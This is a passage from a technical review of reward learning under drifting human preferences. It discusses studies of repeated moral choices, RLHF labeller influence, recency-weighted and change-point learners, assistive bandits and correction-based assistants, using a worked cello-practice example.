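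They also concede that it is wrong to compare a system against no intervention when the person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. If someone's gambling would grow every month without help, a feed that helped them stop would take them further from that baseline each month, and a tight limit on the distance would forbid it.

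## Asking the same people again: reward learning from feedback that drifts

The simulated users in the recommender studies changed their tastes because researchers programmed them to. To measure how much real people's answers change, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this with choices between kidney patients.

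Each participant could take part in up to five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session they saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In two of these pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four facts favoured each patient.

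The researchers analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers, giving every fact a weight. They then compared the choices that models from two sessions predicted in 10,000 random pairs. The predictions agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

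People whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot were harder to predict. A neural network trained on most of one person's answers got the rest wrong 16 percentage points more often for these people than for the steadiest group. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers trained on everybody's answers, but GPT-2 was less accurate for every group.

### Change or noise?

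People changed their answers more often when they found the pair of patients difficult or took more facts into account. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the changes are not just random noise, but random error produces the same pattern. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, someone whose values never change picks the patient they value less 6 per cent of the time if the gap in value is 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time if it is 1.4. Fixed values and random error could therefore account for the whole range.

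The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence that something changed. Models fitted to 60 answers would disagree somewhat even if nobody's values moved, but that disagreement would not grow with the number of days between sessions. Tiredness would not explain the growth either, because it would make the models from the last two sessions disagree most, and those sessions are close together.

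To look for different kinds of change, the researchers split people at the median on both measures. The 196 with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the most important one. Another 55 changed their answers often but kept roughly the same model. The remaining 153 changed both their answers and their model, and the researchers suggest that they either revised how much each fact mattered or answered more randomly. The evidence for revision is that total movement in the weights rises strongly with session number (a correlation of 0.74). This total adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can only rise, and errors in fitting the weights would increase it even if the person's values stayed the same.

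A more useful test is to train a model on one session and check its predictions in later ones. For these 153 people, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was significant for three of the four training sessions. It was small, at about one percentage point each time the number of questions nearly tripled for models trained on the first session. Changing values would cause this, but so would answers that became more random. If answers had become more random, models trained on later sessions should have made more errors from the start. The estimated starting error was 24.3, 26.5, 23.5 and 19.5 per cent for the first to fourth sessions, so it did not grow overall. This favours a real change in how people chose, although many people had dropped out by the later sessions and those who stayed may have been more consistent.

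### Did answering change the answers?

By the end of the fifth session, a participant had made 300 choices of a kind most people never face. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why some participants came to rely on fewer facts. These participants may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, which psychologists call preference construction. An AI system should follow the earlier answers if participants were tired, and the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them.

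If people were forming a view, then answering the questions changed their later answers. The pattern also resembles Hornsby and Love's model, in which each choice moves a person's taste towards the attributes of the chosen option. But the study cannot show that answering caused the change, because everybody answered the same number of questions in each session, so the number of answers rose in step with the number of days. A comparison group that answered only in the first and last sessions would separate the effect of answering from the effect of time.

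The existing data could help a little, because each repeated pair came up twice in a session. People answered other questions between those two showings, but only minutes passed. About two days passed between sessions, with no questions. If answers changed mostly within sessions, answering questions or tiredness would be a likelier cause than the passage of time.

The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's preferences changed, and they want future studies to collect people's reasons too. But the reasons people give may not match their choices. Among people who completed all five sessions, those with the steadiest answers rated more facts as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

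### Different answers from the same values

A person's answers can also change while their values stay the same, if they change how they turn values into answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues caused such a change on purpose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised 2026). They taught people a driving game in which players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 per coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination, then had them compare short clips of play. Because the researchers had set the points, they knew the reward function had not changed.

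People can compare clips by adding up the points in each, or by judging how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. The two methods can disagree. A winning lottery ticket scores more points than a losing one, although buying either was a poor decision. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other:

- **Showing the figure.** Displaying each clip's points, or its shortfall from the best decisions, moved people towards the chosen method in both cases, with about 40 people per group.
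- **Training.** Teaching people to calculate the figure worked for both methods, with ten people per group. When people trained in one game and then judged another, it still worked for points but not for decisions, perhaps because judging decisions takes more effort.
- **Rewording the question.** Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards counting points, with nine people per group. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect.

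Answers that followed the assumed method more closely usually led to a better learned reward function. But although the people trained to count points did so more consistently, the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly.

Ana could give opposite answers to the two wordings on the same evening. On her first evening under the habit-stock rule, the book has the better immediate outcome, but playing is the better decision if she has twenty evenings ahead and cares about them all equally. If a learner used one wording on Monday and the other on Tuesday, it would record a change of taste that had not happened. Some of the kidney participants may also have changed their answers while their values stayed the same, because they settled on a quicker rule for applying those values.

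### A learner that averages two Anas

When a person's values really do change, a learner that assumes they are fixed can settle on an answer the person never gave. Suppose an assistant asks Ana every evening how many minutes of cello she would have liked. She says 0 on each of the first ten evenings and 60 on each of the last ten. The assistant picks the single number that minimizes the squared error over all twenty answers, which is 30, and books half-hour sessions.

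| Minutes of cello | Score from the early Ana | Score from the later Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 60 | −2 | 3 |

Both the early and the later Ana prefer no cello to thirty minutes of it. The early Ana does not want to play at all, and the later Ana would rather read than stop after a half-hour spent mostly tuning and warming up.

Averaging her scores instead of her answers would avoid this mistake. The averages would be −0.75 for thirty minutes, 0 for no cello and 0.5 for an hour. An option that both Anas score below another can never have the highest average. But the assistant has only her answers, and to work out scores from them it would need a common scale for the two Anas.

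### Following a reward that moves

Researchers have developed several methods for learning from drifting preferences, and each assumes something about how preferences change. To compare them, suppose Ana plays on eight evenings in a row and accurately rates each session, which is worth −2 plus her habit stock. Her ratings climb from −2 to 1.95. She then goes away for eight evenings, and the assistant has to predict how much she will enjoy playing when she comes back.

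| Method | Assumption about how preferences move | What it recovers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency weighting, with each rating counting half as much as the next | Total change is limited, so recent answers are the best guide | The present reward | 1.6 |
| Change-point detection | Preferences stay constant except for a few sudden switches | The date of each switch and the reward since the last one | 1.3 |
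| Time-varying weights, with light smoothing | Preferences change only a little from one evening to the next | The reward on each evening | About 2 |
| Linear drift, from the last two ratings | Preferences move at a steady rate | The present reward and its trend | 4.3 |

The session is worth −1.30 to her, as in the earlier example of a long break. All four methods predict that she will enjoy it because they track her taste by date, but her taste depends on how much she has played recently. The linear prediction is above 3, the most a session could be worth to her.

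*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses recency weighting to train language models on choices between pairs of responses. A choice made at time t gets the weight γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a choice counts half as much as one made about 14 steps later. If we applied this method to Ana's twenty answers with γ at 0.7, it would book 58 minutes instead of 30.

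Their guarantee assumes that preferences move by no more than a known total, B, and sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where d is the number of features that describe a response. If B is 2, d is 8 and T is 100, γ is 0.95.

They tested the method on simulated drift, for example by labelling older choices with one reward model and newer ones with another. When the switch came late and most preferences had flipped, their method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. With no drift, the two methods were equally accurate.

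Discounting old answers also discards information. If Ana gives one answer every evening and γ is 0.95, the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted answers, however long the record. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) applies recency weights to people who adapt as they work with a robot, and notes that the weights can reduce the error from drift but not the error from noisy measurements. When the activity drives the change, B also depends on what the assistant does, so the designer cannot look it up in advance. An assistant that books the cello every evening will change Ana far more than one that never does.

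A change-point method compares the hypothesis that preferences never switched with hypotheses that they switched on particular dates. If Ana plays on 12 of 100 evenings and then on 73 of the next 100, her record is about 10¹⁸ times more probable if her preference switched between the two periods than if it stayed fixed. The method estimates when the change happened but not why. A habit can also produce a sudden change in behaviour while the reward rises only gradually, as when a short-sighted Ana's stock passes the threshold.

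Other researchers assume different patterns. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) covers steady drift, regular cycles and returns to earlier preferences. *PEARL* (2026) includes a test in which preferences change quickly and then settle, on the grounds that they do not drift forever. In that test, 75 per cent of simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training. By the tenth round, a program that had kept trying new options during the change was 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best. Ana's stock also settles while she plays every evening, but it falls as soon as she stops.

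IRL can be adapted by letting the weights that a person puts on each feature vary with time. To keep the weights from changing freely every evening, the learner adds a penalty for change, such as

λ × the sum over all evenings of [w(t + 1) − w(t)]²

where w(t) is the weight on evening t and λ sets how strongly the learner resists change. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a related idea for recommender systems, with a separate set of preferences for each time period.

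When accounts fit equally well, the penalty determines which one the learner chooses, and that choice can be wrong. In the earlier example, Ana played the cello to make later evenings better, but a constant liking for it fitted her record just as well. Constant weights carry no penalty, so the learner would conclude that her taste had never changed, although the reward for playing had risen from −1 to 3.22.

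A learner could instead make the reward depend on both the date and how much Ana has played. But while she plays every evening, the two increase together, so the learner needs breaks or random starts to separate their effects, as with purchase records.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help someone whose reward function is fixed but who does not know it yet. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. In each round the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the suggestions but not the rewards.

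If the person knows what they like and only occasionally slips, the robot can choose whatever they suggest most often. This can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose a book is always worth 0 to Ana and a cello session is worth 1 on average, but her first session happens to be worth less than 0. If she suggests whatever has gone best so far, she will suggest the book every evening, and a robot that copies her will never give her another session. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by occasionally trying every option, less and less often over time, as long as the person suggests whatever has gone best so far more often than anything else.

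Researchers tested robots with simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, earning a reward of 0 or 1 each time. One kind of simulated person usually chose the option that had given the best rewards so far but chose at random one time in ten. A robot trained to help this kind of person raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. In a separate test, the researchers made the same mistaken assumption when estimating people's rewards from five choices. For three of the five kinds of simulated people, the estimate was worse than having no evidence.

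The people easiest to help were not the best learners. Someone who repeats an option after it pays and switches after it doesn't will do badly alone, because they keep leaving the best option. But each of their suggestions shows the robot whether the last round paid, so the robot can do the learning for them. With the robot's help, they scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted player scored 3.2 points less. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to risk-averse people and to rewards that the robot can observe.

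In all of this work, the best option is fixed and the robot has to find it. But if playing raises the reward, how the robot searches affects which option turns out best. Under the habit-stock rule, if the robot has Ana try the cello once every ten evenings, each session is worth about −1.9 to her, so she keeps suggesting the book. If it has her play eight evenings in a row, the last session is worth 1.95, and she keeps suggesting the cello.

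### Assistants that learn from corrections

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* reports experiments on assistants that remember what each user likes. Some assistants asked the user before acting when they had no relevant memory, some learned from the user's corrections afterwards, and some did both. Language models simulated the users, 40 in a household setting and 20 in online shopping. Partway through, the researchers replaced each user's tastes with new ones and gave the assistants a chance to relearn. The table shows the percentage of tasks they then got right from memory.

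| Assistant | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 68.8 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the assistant that only asked beforehand did worse than the one with no memory. It had stored a clear answer for each task, so it had stopped asking, but the answers were out of date. The researchers prove a general version of this result for preferences that switch at most K times. If nothing else is uncertain, an assistant that updates after its first mistake makes about K mistakes in total, while one that never receives corrections keeps making mistakes.

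Even with feedback, an assistant's estimate of a person's preferences lags behind changes in them, because the feedback comes after each action. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system that summarises product reviews to suit each reader, reports such a lag with a simulated reader whose interests shifted. The system's estimate recovered better when it chose its material partly at random.

Corrections worked in these experiments because the researchers changed the users' tastes from outside, which made the assistant's remembered answers wrong. When the activity itself changes a person's tastes, they can move towards what the assistant provides. Suppose it schedules the cello for Ana by mistake and she is too polite to complain. By the fourth evening a session is worth 0.44 to her, more than the book, and she no longer has anything to correct. An assistant that learns only from corrections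 would have no sign that her preferences had changed.
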